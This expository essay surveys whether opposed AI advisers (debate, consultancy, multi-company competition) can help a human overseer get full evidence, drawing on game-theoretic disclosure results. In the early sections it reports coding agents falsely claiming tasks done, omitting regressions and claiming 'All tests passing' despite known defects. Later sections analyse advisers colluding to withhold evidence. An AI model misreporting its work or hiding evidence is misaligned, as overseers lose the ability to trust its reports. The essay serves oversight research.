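# Giving AI advisers to a human overseer opposed incentives

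## Advisers, evidence and the overseer's problem

People who have to make a decision often know less about it than their advisers do. A minister depends on officials, a court on expert witnesses, and a patient on a doctor. If the advisers prefer a particular outcome, they may share only the information that favours it. One old remedy is to hear advisers who want different outcomes, so that each has a reason to bring up what the others would leave out. AI researchers have been working on a version in which the advisers are AI systems, but it is far from obvious how to give such systems opposed incentives.

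Here, an *adviser* is a person or AI system that has information and tries to influence a decision. The *overseer* is the human who makes the decision based on what the advisers say.

Much software development already works this way. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, and the developer who set the task often reads the agent's closing report instead of following each step. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 such reports with records of what the agents had done, and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the work to the wrong place and reported "Done". The report did not show that the delivery the user had asked for had not happened.

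Other reports go wrong by leaving something out. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of AI systems that build other agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash omitted from its final report four regressions (things that had got worse) it had recorded for the version it delivered. An agent in *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception, identified a defect, left it unfixed and reported "All tests passing", which was true of the tests it could see. Outright false claims of completion may be rarer than these examples suggest. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), fourteen configurations of coding agents could take a shortcut that made the job look finished. In 12 runs, most of them never both took the shortcut and claimed the job was done.

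### Why an omission is harder to catch than a lie

An *omission* is relevant evidence that an adviser has but does not show, whether deliberately or not. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes an example from a simulated shop. An agent noted in its private reasoning that there was a constraint on cancelling an order but never told the user, who went ahead with the cancellation. When another agent mentioned the constraint, the user did not cancel.

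Psychologists who study lying point out that investigators usually catch liars by checking what they said, so a person who only leaves something out gives them nothing false to find. That person can also claim to have forgotten. Investigators therefore need other evidence, such as camera footage, as Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Omission Lies*. They sent 152 people to follow a man who met two others, then told some of them to leave one or both meetings out of their account. What these people did report was truthful, but it differed slightly from the accounts of people with nothing to hide, who reported more complications. In a later experiment with 145 people, described in *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2026) instead found that people who hid a meeting gave more stock, general details. Average differences of this kind would give an overseer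 little help in judging a single report.

People also seem to prefer misleading others this way. In research that Warwick Business School describes, participants chose selective truths more often than direct lies. They deceived less when they knew the other person would find out, but they still chose selective truths more often than lies.

AI assistants produce the same kind of gap without any evident wish to mislead. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested assistants that keep notes about their users. With one saved line, that the user prefers short and simple answers, all five models more often dropped information that the user needed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the share of such answers rose from 16% to 64%, for GPT-6 Luna from 4% to 12%, and between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. In a harsher version, the model had picked up a no-warnings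 preference from a web page. A user with an attached garage then asked where to set up a generator out of the rain, and the whole answer was "Under an eave or awning." The warning about carbon monoxide had gone, and a fact-checker would have passed what was left. (How much damage such gaps do is less clear: a secondary test with a model as the reader found little harm to its decisions.)

A second model used for checking may miss omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built pairs of clinical notes that differed in one respect and asked AI judges to score them against the transcript of the consultation. When the flawed note contained added or altered content, the eight judge designs ranked it below the clean version in 79% to 94% of pairs. When it was missing a fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. *AbsenceBench*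 (2025) offers the hypothesis that models miss omissions because their attention mechanism has no text to attend to where something is missing.

Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The comparison is loose because the task was different, but it means the concern about a *human* overseer rests more on the argument that an omission leaves nothing on the page to check than on measured detection rates.

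The AI judges did better when they first listed every fact in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the better of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, and it needed the transcript. An overseer who had the full record and the time to list its contents would hardly need an adviser. A second adviser with the same record can point to the missing item, giving the overseer something specific to check, but whether it will do so depends on its incentives.

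### Preferences, games and training rewards

Economists describe what an adviser stands to gain in terms of preferences and utility. A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes, such as an adviser ranking a plan's approval above its rejection. *Utility* is a number assigned to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, economists usually assume that people compare their options by average utility, weighting each outcome's utility by its probability.

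Game theory studies situations in which one party's best choice depends on what another will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a fugitive who must cross a river while an armed pursuer waits at one of the bridges. The fugitive can study and avoid falling rocks, but the pursuer is trying to anticipate the fugitive's reasoning. A simpler version has only two bridges, both equally safe. If both parties choose a bridge by tossing a coin, the fugitive escapes half the time. Neither could improve their chances by switching to a fixed bridge while the other kept tossing. A situation in which no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour is an *equilibrium*. The story is also a *zero-sum game*, in which any gain for one party is an equal loss for the other. If an escape scores 1 for the fugitive and −1 for the pursuer, and a capture the reverse,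 the scores always add up to zero.

An equilibrium between the advisers can be bad for the overseer, who is a sort of bystander to their contest. The overseer needs an equilibrium in which the advisers reveal the evidence.

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters, which training adjusts. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces responses, a procedure gives each one a numerical score called the *training reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward may come from an answer key, human ratings or another model's verdict. The person or model that gives the verdict, in training or in an experiment, is called the *judge* and stands in for the overseer.

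The way training computes rewards can be enough to set two roles against each other. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one role solve a mathematics problem, another criticise the solution, and a weaker judge model vote eight times. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's 0.25. The two rewards add up to one, but subtracting a half from each would make the game zero-sum without changing either role's best move.

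In training, a "reward" is a number used to calculate changes to the model's parameters. Only the changed parameters remain after training. The word can mislead readers who think of a worker's bonus, which the worker keeps and presumably wanted beforehand.

### The debate proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the first well-known plan to set AI advisers against each other. They reasoned that people can train a system on tasks whose results they can judge, but that future systems will do work too complicated for anyone to judge directly. To address this, they proposed a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. The agents then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent won. Because the game is zero-sum, training pushes each agent to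 win as often as possible.

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer and sounds better. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, a flaw the judge had not thought of, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that the two agents thought would decide the question, rather than a full list of considerations about Alaska and Bali.

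The method depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." An example from mathematics shows how this could be true. Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half, Bob again names a faulty part, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to check some addition and test whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play, a judge capable only of quick calculations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, roughly the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. They offered this as an analogy, since neither people nor trained models play perfectly.

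They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The players were a search algorithm with full access to the judge, so the result is evidence about the game but tells us little about what training would produce. Players could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them. This rule was very important because, as the authors noted, debate about a hidden source only works if the debaters cannot lie about what they reveal from it.

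Debate in this form is a training procedure. After training, the agents can stop once they have stated their answers, so a person who asks where to go on holiday may read only "Alaska", with no opposing argument. An overseer who hears two advisers before every decision is using the same idea differently, and an argument for one use does not necessarily apply to the other. In the original game, both agents also choose what to argue for, rather than being assigned sides. The hope was that in equilibrium both would tell the truth as convincingly as they could.

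Irving and colleagues described several things that might go wrong. People may go on believing a false statement that suits them, whatever Bob says. Agents that have both become honest may forget how to expose lies, so that lying becomes a winning strategy again. Training a system to be convincing also sounds uncomfortably close to training it to deceive. Rewarding both agents whenever both seem honest might ease that last worry, but Irving and colleagues thought it would make matters worse because the two could then collude on a consistent falsehood, so the design has to keep their interests opposed.

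### One adviser or two

To test whether an opponent helps, researchers need a comparison without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can only ask questions. The experimenters assign the answer, which is wrong half the time. The experts were people who had read a science-fiction story that the judges had not. Experts could quote from the story, and the software marked quotations as genuine. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

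The judges' errors are more informative than the ten-point difference between debate and consultancy. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge never got the key evidence out of the expert, and there was no opponent to present it. Debate did better only with skilled human debaters. When GPT-4 played the expert, debate and consultancy worked about equally well.

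Consultancy may also be too easy to beat, since its consultant is wrong half the time by design. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) includes a milder variant, open consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own answer. The judge, a language model, found the consultant equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. Someone deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in much the same position as this judge, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes.

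### Ten tests, and what a designer controls

For example, an overseer might have to approve or reject a software change that should pass at least 7 of 10 tests. The change passed 6, so the right decision is to reject it. The advisers have all ten results and can withhold any of them but not forge them.

*Verifiable evidence* is information that an adviser can show or withhold but cannot forge. Coding agents sometimes misstate test results. Of 339 faulty claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 21 misreported the outcome of a check. Assuming that an adviser cannot forge a test result is therefore reasonable only if the adviser shows the result by handing over the test system's own log, which the overseer can open.

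Economists have proved theorems about when an overseer in such a position ends up deciding as if all the evidence had been disclosed, an outcome called *full revelation*. The most important condition here is that the advisers have *opposed interests*, meaning that whenever the overseer is about to make a mistake, at least one adviser gains by correcting it. This is an assumption about the advisers' preferences, which the theorems take as given. This raises no problem in economics, where an agent is by definition something that has preferences.

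A designer can shape a language model's preferences only indirectly, through instructions (such as an order to argue for rejection), the behavior that training rewards, and the data the model learns from. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the web page that announced the proposal, described debate as a way to get a training signal for complex goals, not as a way to guarantee that those goals are robust. It is therefore an open question whether any combination of these methods produces two advisers with the opposed interests that the theorems require, or only two systems that act as if they had those interests while conditions resemble their training.

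## What the disclosure theorems mean by opposed interests

Milgrom and Roberts (1985; journal version 1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision-maker, here the overseer, can rely on advisers who hold verifiable evidence and have a stake in the decision. They found that a sophisticated overseer, meaning one who knows what evidence exists and what the adviser wants, may need only one adviser, however biased. An unsophisticated overseer can make the wrong decision even with several advisers, unless the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

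The ten-test case, in which the change needed seven passes and got six, shows the difference.

### Reading an adviser's silence

Suppose there is only one adviser, who wants the change approved. The overseer knows this, and knows that there were ten tests and that the adviser has every result. The adviser shows six passes. A seventh would have secured approval, so the overseer concludes that there wasn't one, counts the four unseen results as failures and rejects the change. If the change had passed seven tests, the adviser would have shown seven passes and won approval. The overseer gets both cases right, although the adviser never shows a failure.

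Economists call this *unravelling*. An adviser with ten passes shows all ten, because otherwise the overseer might think the change is worse than it is. An adviser who holds something back can then have at most nine, so an adviser with nine gains by showing all nine, and the same reasoning applies to eight, seven and so on. Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015) describes a sceptical buyer who reads "not more than 30% fat" as exactly 30%. If the buyer always assumes the worst that the seller's statement allows, there is an equilibrium with the same outcome as if the buyer knew everything.

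What counts as least favourable depends on the adviser's aim. An adviser who wanted rejection would show failures and hide passes, so the overseer would have to count the unseen results as passes. An overseer who doesn't know the adviser's aim can't tell whether to count unseen results as passes or failures.

Sometimes silence has no worst interpretation. In an example from *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026), an incumbent politician learns whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the voter better, and can reveal this or say nothing. The voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the worse one and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent, so the incumbent loses the election by revealing the truth, whichever challenger is better. The voter could induce the incumbent to reveal it only by treating silence as strong evidence for one particular challenger. But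 the voter has no grounds for choosing that challenger over the other, because the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent in both cases.

The results also depend on how many options the decision-maker has. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) points out that the classic one-adviser results assume that the adviser always wants more of something and that the decision-maker can choose any amount of it, such as a quantity to buy. An overseer who can only approve or reject doesn't fit the second assumption. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies decision-makers with a limited set of options and concludes that full revelation may not be the only relevant outcome, even if the adviser can prove any true fact.

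Such a case is easy to construct with the ten tests. Suppose every score from zero to ten is equally likely, and the overseer approves whenever the expected score is at least seven. The adviser shows exactly six passes whenever there are six or more. An overseer who sees six passes then knows only that the score is between six and ten, so the expected score is eight and the overseer approves. Changes that passed only six tests get through, and an adviser with a better change has no reason to show more. The overseer could prevent this by announcing beforehand that unseen results count as failures, and then sticking to it.

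Unravelling also depends on knowing how much evidence there is. It fails, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains, when the amount is uncertain and the adviser cannot prove that there is nothing more. An adviser with bad evidence can then pass for one with none. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give a formula for what an overseer should believe after hearing nothing:

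belief after silence = [(1 − p) / (1 − p + pF)] × π + [pF / (1 − p + pF)] × m

Here p is the probability that the adviser has evidence, F is the probability that such evidence is bad enough to hide, π is the overseer's prior belief, and m is the average belief the hidden evidence would have justified. The two fractions are the probabilities that a silent adviser has no evidence and that it is hiding some.

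For instance, a single log might show whether a change is safe, where the chance beforehand is 50%. If the adviser is certain to have the log and shows nothing, the overseer can be sure the change is unsafe. If the adviser has an 80% chance of having the log, there is still a 17% chance after silence that the change is safe. If the adviser has only a 50% chance of having it, that figure is 33%. So even a careful overseer learns less from silence when the adviser is more likely to be ignorant.

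### The condition and its proof

Now suppose the overseer doesn't know there were ten tests and approves if at least 70% of the results shown are passes. If one adviser shows six passes and no failures, the overseer sees a 100% pass rate and approves.

A second adviser has the same ten results and wants the change rejected. It shows the four failures, which lowers the share of passes to 60%, and the overseer rejects the change. The second adviser is as biased as the first, and would have hidden the passes if it had been the only adviser. But if the change had passed eight tests, the first adviser could have shown all eight against the second's two failures, and the overseer would rightly have approved it.

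In general, let e stand for all the evidence and r(e) for the decision the overseer would make after seeing all of it. Let uᵢ(d, e) be the utility that adviser i gets from decision d when the evidence is e. The advisers have opposed interests if, for every possible e and every wrong decision d, there is some adviser i for whom

uᵢ(r(e), e) > uᵢ(d, e).

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) explain in *Competition in Persuasion* that if, in every state of the world, some adviser wants that state known, full revelation is the only equilibrium.

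1. Suppose there is an equilibrium in which, for some evidence e, the overseer makes a wrong decision d.
2. Because interests are opposed, some adviser prefers r(e) to d.
3. That adviser can show all of e. Nobody can forge a result that contradicts it or take back what the adviser has shown, so the overseer now decides r(e).
4. The adviser has gained by changing only its own behaviour. The situation was therefore not an equilibrium after all.

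An equilibrium with the right decision does exist: if both advisers show everything, neither can change the outcome by holding something back. (The proof assumes that advisers don't randomise. If they do, an adviser has to compare full disclosure with a gamble over several possible decisions, and more can go wrong. With only two options the argument goes through unchanged.)

The overseer in this proof only needs to decide correctly once all the evidence is disclosed, and doesn't need to know what the advisers want or even suspect that something is missing. The theorem guarantees the correct decision, but some evidence may never be disclosed. With eight passes and two failures, for example, the first adviser could stop after disclosing five passes, because five passes and both failures already give a pass rate of 71%.

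### An option that nobody wants

If the only options are approval and rejection, an adviser who always wants approval and another who always wants rejection satisfy the condition, because whichever decision is right, one of them wants it.

This can fail when there is a third option. Suppose the evidence includes signs that the test machine was faulty, so the overseer should postpone the decision and run the tests again. One adviser most wants approval and the other most wants rejection, but both rank postponement last. If the overseer is about to approve, neither adviser mentions the machine, because both prefer approval to postponement. The overseer then makes the wrong decision, even though the advisers argue fiercely about whether to approve or reject.

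A zero-sum reward would rule this out. If postponing instead of approving costs one adviser something, it must benefit the other by the same amount, and the other will then bring up the machine. The only gap left is indifference, where the right and the wrong decision are worth the same to both. (With many advisers a looser requirement may be enough, the convex hull condition, under which some weighted average of their utilities comes close to the overseer's own.)

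### Partial proof and costly lies

Advisers can often prove some things but not others. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) looked for rules that lead a decision-maker to correct conclusions even when the decision-maker knows very little about the advisers' preferences or strategies. They found that the advisers need to be able to prove surprisingly little if the decision-maker knows that their preferences conflict, because some adviser will then have an incentive to correct any mistaken inference.

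The ten tests can illustrate how little proof is needed. Suppose the adviser who wants approval can prove nothing and only states a result for each test, while the opponent can prove any individual failure. The overseer believes the statement unless the opponent disproves part of it, in which case the overseer rejects the change. If the change passed only six tests, any statement that claims seven or more must report a pass on at least one test that failed, and the opponent can disprove it with that test's log alone. If the change passed seven, a truthful statement leaves the opponent with nothing to disprove, so the overseer believes it.

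Matters are worse if both advisers can misstate the evidence and neither can prove the other wrong. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2022) analyses two equally informed advisers with conflicting interests who report a number to a decision-maker with two options. Either adviser can misreport the number, but loses more the larger the misstatement. Misreporting occurs in every equilibrium of this model.

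Honesty is unstable here. When a change has passed six tests, claiming seven is a small lie that might win approval. An overseer who hears "seven" from one adviser and "six" from the other knows that somebody is misreporting, but not who.

Vaccari's model has equilibria in which the decision-maker always chooses correctly, but they depend on the decision-maker's beliefs jumping abruptly in response to small differences between reports, and Vaccari considers them implausible. In the equilibria he regards as robust, the decision-maker learns the truth only some of the time. The decision-maker reliably learns of large differences in quality, because a lie big enough to reverse the decision would not be worth telling, and makes mistakes when the options are close. Vaccari also shows that in these equilibria a single neutral inquiry may serve a court better than two opposed parties, which cannot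 happen when the evidence is fully verifiable.

If coding agents hand over the test system's log, the original theorem applies. If they only describe the log, Vaccari's model applies, and it isn't obvious that a language model loses anything by misreporting unless its training penalized it for doing so.

### Two advisers with different evidence

The proof also requires the adviser who would gain from a correction to have the evidence for it. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies in which this requirement isn't met. Each drug works well for a given customer with probability 0.2. Half of the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy that drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can either let customers find out how well its own drug would work for them or leave them uninformed.

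If neither company informs its customers, each sells to 25% of them. If only one does, its share falls to 20%, since most people learn that its drug would do little for them, and its rival's rises to 40%. If both do, each sells to 34%. Both therefore stay quiet, though both would sell more if they could agree to be open. Their rivalry has made the customers *less* informed. But if each company can also publish results about the other's drug, each wants to expose its rival, and full revelation becomes an equilibrium.

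In the model of Kartik and colleagues, each adviser may or may not receive a signal of their own. If showing and hiding evidence cost nothing, each adviser discloses exactly what they would have disclosed alone, so a rival adds evidence of their own but does not make the first adviser reveal more. If disclosure is costly, adding an adviser with the opposite bias can even leave the decision-maker worse off.

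This can make it better to hire two advisers with the same bias. *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games* (Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee, 2017) considers a decision-maker choosing a number between 0 and 1, such as how strict a regulation should be. Each of two experts either knows the right number or knows nothing, and an informed expert can pretend to know nothing. An expert wants the number to be either as low as possible or as high as possible. If the two experts want opposite things, only one of them is willing to report any given right number, so the decision-maker depends on that expert being informed. If both want a low number, neither will reveal that the right number is high, but the decision-maker has two chances of learning that it is low.

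Which panel is better depends on whether the experts tend to be informed at the same time. Suppose every number is equally likely to be right, the overseer's loss is the squared error, and each expert is informed half the time. The model then gives the following average losses.

| | Opposed experts | Like-minded experts |
|---|---|---|
| Informed independently of each other | 0.042 | 0.037 |
| Always informed together | 0.042 | 0.057 |

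Bhattacharya and colleagues prove more generally that an opposed panel is better than a like-minded one when the correlation between the experts' information is above some threshold, and worse below it. It therefore makes sense to give opposed incentives to advisers who have read the same files. The case for doing so is weaker if two AI advisers search separately and find different things.

### Bargains between advisers

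In the proof, one adviser at a time considers changing its behaviour. Two advisers acting together might find something that suits them both.

The advisers could trade across decisions. Suppose the overseer should reject the first of two software changes and approve the second. The adviser who favours approval values getting the first change approved at 3 and the second at 1. The adviser who favours rejection values getting the first change rejected at 1 and the second at 3. If each shows whatever evidence helps its side, the overseer decides correctly and each adviser gets 1. If the adviser who favours rejection withholds the first change's failed tests, and the adviser who favours approval withholds the second change's passed tests, the overseer gets both decisions wrong and each adviser gets 3.

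The advisers' interests are opposed on each decision taken separately, yet both gain from the deal. Each would gain more by breaking it, so they need a way to enforce it, such as the prospect of many more decisions. A reward that is zero-sum on every decision removes the temptation to make such a deal, because no deal can then raise both advisers' totals.

Advisers may also keep quiet without having agreed to. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when advisers speak in turn, one might withhold helpful evidence because revealing it would provoke the others into revealing more. If interests are opposed in the sense defined above, this silence cannot keep a wrong decision in place for long, because some adviser prefers the decision that follows from all the evidence and loses nothing if more is revealed.

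### Advisers who choose what to investigate

The advisers discussed so far start out with the evidence, but an AI adviser may have to decide which tests to run or which files to search before knowing what it will find. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) study advisers who choose their investigations this way in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*. With two or more advisers, full revelation is always an equilibrium, because no adviser can undo what another has revealed. This holds even if they would all prefer to reveal nothing, so it is not very reassuring. It is more useful to know when full revelation is the *only* equilibrium.

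Even advisers with exactly opposed preferences may have no reason to investigate. Suppose an adviser's payoff rises linearly with the overseer's confidence that a change is sound. An investigation might raise or lower that confidence, but if the overseer reasons correctly, their expected confidence afterward equals their confidence beforehand. The expected payoffs of the adviser and its opponent are therefore the same with or without the investigation.

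The payoff therefore has to depart from a straight line. If v(μ) is an adviser's expected payoff when the overseer holds belief μ, then between any two possible states there must be beliefs μ and μ′ and a weight γ between 0 and 1 for which

v(γμ + (1 − γ)μ′) ≠ γv(μ) + (1 − γ)v(μ′).

An all-or-nothing decision has this property, because the payoff jumps when the overseer switches from rejecting to approving. A training reward equal to one side's share of a judge's votes, like the one Kenton and colleagues used, would lack the property if the votes tracked the judge's confidence. This is a concern only for evidence the advisers have not yet found, because an adviser who already holds a result knows which way it will move the overseer.

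Gentzkow and Kamenica let advisers coordinate the results of their investigations in any way they like. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, reach a similar result for advisers who investigate independently. Their argument is easiest to follow when a change is either sound or unsound, and the overseer approves it if at least 60% confident that it is sound.

Either adviser can guarantee itself the payoff from full revelation by investigating everything. Because the game is zero-sum, neither can get more than that in equilibrium. If the opponent's investigation sometimes leaves open whether a change is sound, the adviser who wants approval can choose an investigation that occasionally produces very strong evidence of soundness, short of proof. That evidence outweighs any inconclusive result from the opponent, so some unsound changes are approved and the adviser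 gets more than it would from full revelation. This cannot happen in equilibrium, so the opponent has to investigate until nothing is left open.

The nonlinearity condition fails when there are many states and few actions. The ten tests have eleven possible scores, but the overseer has only two options. Scores of eight and nine both lead to approval, so the payoff is flat between them, and neither adviser gains or loses when the overseer learns which score is correct. Ravindran and Cui show that with finitely many actions, and leaving aside exact ties, every equilibrium fully reveals the state only if the overseer has a different best action in every state.

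They illustrate this with an oil lobby and an environmental lobby that commission reports for a politician. The threat from climate change may be low, medium or high, and the politician can pass no law, a weak one or a strong one. If each threat level calls for a different response, the politician always learns the level. If medium and high both call for the strong law, the reports may not reveal which of the two it is. The politician still chooses correctly, as the overseer of the ten tests would. But an overseer who also wanted to know *how* good the change was, perhaps to decide later whether to trust the same agent again, might not find out.

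### Requirements for AI advisers

Someone who wanted to rely on these theorems with two AI advisers would have to meet all of their premises:

1. For every mistake that the overseer could make, at least one adviser prefers the right decision to the mistake. This includes mistakes about options that neither adviser is arguing for, such as postponing.
2. That adviser has the evidence that would correct the mistake. If it has to search for the evidence first, its expected payoff must give it a reason to search.
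3. The evidence reaches the overseer in a form that the advisers cannot alter, or each adviser can at least disprove the other's false claims.
4. Showing the evidence costs the adviser less than it gains from the correction.
5. The advisers cannot make bargains and keep them, either within one decision or across many.
6. The overseer takes in everything that the advisers show and decides correctly once all of it is there. Gentzkow and Kamenica state this assumption openly: in their models no adviser can drown out another with useless messages. A person reading two long reports from language models gets no such guarantee.
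7. The preferences in the first premise are what actually determines which evidence each adviser shows, including in situations unlike any it met in training.

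## Biases that cancel across many advisers

A designer who sets two advisers' rewards can make them zero-sum. Someone who consults several companies' chatbots can't set their rewards, and the companies are unlikely to want exactly opposite things. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the overseer may still decide well if the advisers' biases cancel in a weighted average, even if no two advisers have exactly opposite incentives.

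Their example is a doctor who consults AI models about which drug to prescribe. Each model belongs to a drug company that wants patients to do well but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose that companies A, B and C make one drug each, and that a company's utility is the patient's benefit plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its drug. For one patient, the numbers might be these:

| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
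|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Utility of company A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Utility of company B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Utility of company C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Average of the three companies | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Each company prefers its own drug, but averaged across the companies, the value of every drug is the patient's benefit plus 0.1. Adding the same amount to every option doesn't change their order, so ranking the drugs by this average gives the same result as the doctor's own ranking.

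### The convex hull condition

In general, let u(d, y) be the overseer's utility from decision d when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(d, y) be the utility of adviser i. The condition is that there are weights w₁ to wₖ and a constant c such that, for every decision and every state,

|w₁U₁(d, y) + … + wₖUₖ(d, y) + c − u(d, y)| ≤ ε.

The weights are zero or positive and add up to one. The constant c removes whatever the average adds to all options alike, so it is −0.1 in the drug example. The number ε is the largest gap that remains. The *convex hull* of the advisers' utilities is the set of all their weighted averages, so the condition requires one of these averages, shifted by a constant, to be within ε of the overseer's utility. Such weights must exist, but the overseer doesn't need to know them.

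If ε is zero, the condition implies the opposed interests that the disclosure theorems require. When the overseer does better under the right decision than under a wrong one, the advisers' weighted average is also higher, so at least one adviser must prefer the right decision. The condition also rules out bargains among all the advisers that harm the overseer. If every adviser did better by hiding evidence than by showing it, their weighted average would be higher too, and so the overseer would also be better off.

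The two advisers who traded one software change for another could both gain and leave the overseer worse off because no single pair of weights works for both decisions. For the first change, the adviser who favours rejection would need more than three times the other's weight. For the second, the weights would have to be reversed.

### Companies that fix their rules in advance

In this setup the strategic players are mainly the companies, although Collina and colleagues note that they could also be AI systems that train other AI systems. Each company first commits to a *conversation rule*, which determines how its AI model replies to anything the overseer writes, given the information the model has. A company makes such a commitment when it deploys a model with fixed parameters. The overseer learns the rules, talks to each model separately and then decides. All the models have the same information.

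A company clearly has preferences, so this avoids the question of whether a language model has any. But the company must be able to train a model that follows the rule it chose.

The benchmark is an ideal adviser who wants exactly what the overseer wants. The first result assumes that this adviser could lead the overseer to the best decision in every case, for instance by handing over everything it knows. The overseer's expected utility is then within 2ε of the benchmark in every equilibrium, for the following reasons:

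1. In equilibrium, no company gains by switching to the ideal adviser's rule.
2. If one did switch, the overseer would make the best decision every time, whichever company it was. All the companies are therefore comparing the same two outcomes.
3. Each company likes the equilibrium at least as much as the ideal outcome, so the weighted average of their utilities is at least as high in equilibrium.
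4. That average, once shifted by c, differs from the overseer's utility by at most ε in each outcome. The overseer therefore loses at most 2ε.

The second result requires less of the ideal adviser, who only has to give the overseer good estimates of what each decision is worth. But the overseer must commit to reporting honest estimates in every round and then choosing at random, with better-looking decisions more likely to be chosen (economists call this *quantal response*). The overseer's information must also be less useful to someone who already has the models' information, and vice versa.

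This guarantee includes extra losses, which shrink very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two options and ε = 0, the conversation must last more than 10²⁴ rounds of messages before the formula limits the total loss to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real conversations might do far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

In the third result, the overseer tries out all the models, picks the most useful one and ignores the rest. The other companies still care what the overseer decides. If the overseer did more than 2ε worse than the benchmark, any company could get its model picked by offering the ideal adviser's rule, and at least one would prefer the outcome. The third result needs no assumption about how much an ideal adviser could convey, so it may be the most useful of the three for someone choosing a single supplier.

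All three results depend on the companies responding to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose utilities add up to the judge's own. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge acquits when the odds are even. If each lawyer plans as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer describes all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent. The odds of guilt in this group are even, so the judge acquits them all, but would convict if the group included any more guilty defendants. A third of all defendants are therefore guilty but acquitted, even though the lawyers' biases cancel perfectly. Companies that design their models without considering what rival models reveal could produce a similar result.

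### When the biases stop cancelling

Small changes to the drug example leave a bias in the average. The table shows the effect of each change alone, with the weights that give the smallest ε.

| Change | What the average adds | ε | Largest loss allowed (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 to every drug | 0 | 0 |
| The doctor can also prescribe nothing | 0.1 to every drug, 0 to no drug | 0.05 | 0.10 |
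| Company C leaves but its drug remains | 0.15 to drugs A and B, 0 to drug C | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| All three companies also add 0.4 to surgery | 0.4 to surgery, 0.1 to every drug | 0.15 | 0.30 |

No company earns a bonus when the doctor prescribes nothing, so the average is now biased towards drugs. Suppose some patients would get 0.65 without treatment and 0.6 from any drug. If the doctor prescribed each drug to a third of them, every company would average 0.7, so all three would gain by agreeing not to reveal that these patients do better without treatment.

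Without an agreement, rivalry may still protect these patients. If the doctor is about to prescribe drug A, companies B and C gain nothing from the sale and would rather the patient went untreated, so they would show the evidence if they could do so patient by patient. If company C has left, company B still has a reason to point out that drug C is better than drug A. The losses in the table are upper limits.

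A bias that all the companies share is more serious. Suppose a patient would get 0.6 from drug B and 0.55 from surgery. Surgery costs more, and all three companies favour it by 0.4. Even company B then prefers surgery, by 0.95 to 0.9, so no company has a reason to correct the doctor. Adding companies would not help. With ten companies and ten drugs, the equal-weight average would still add 0.4 to surgery but only 0.03 to each drug.

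### One adviser, or many users

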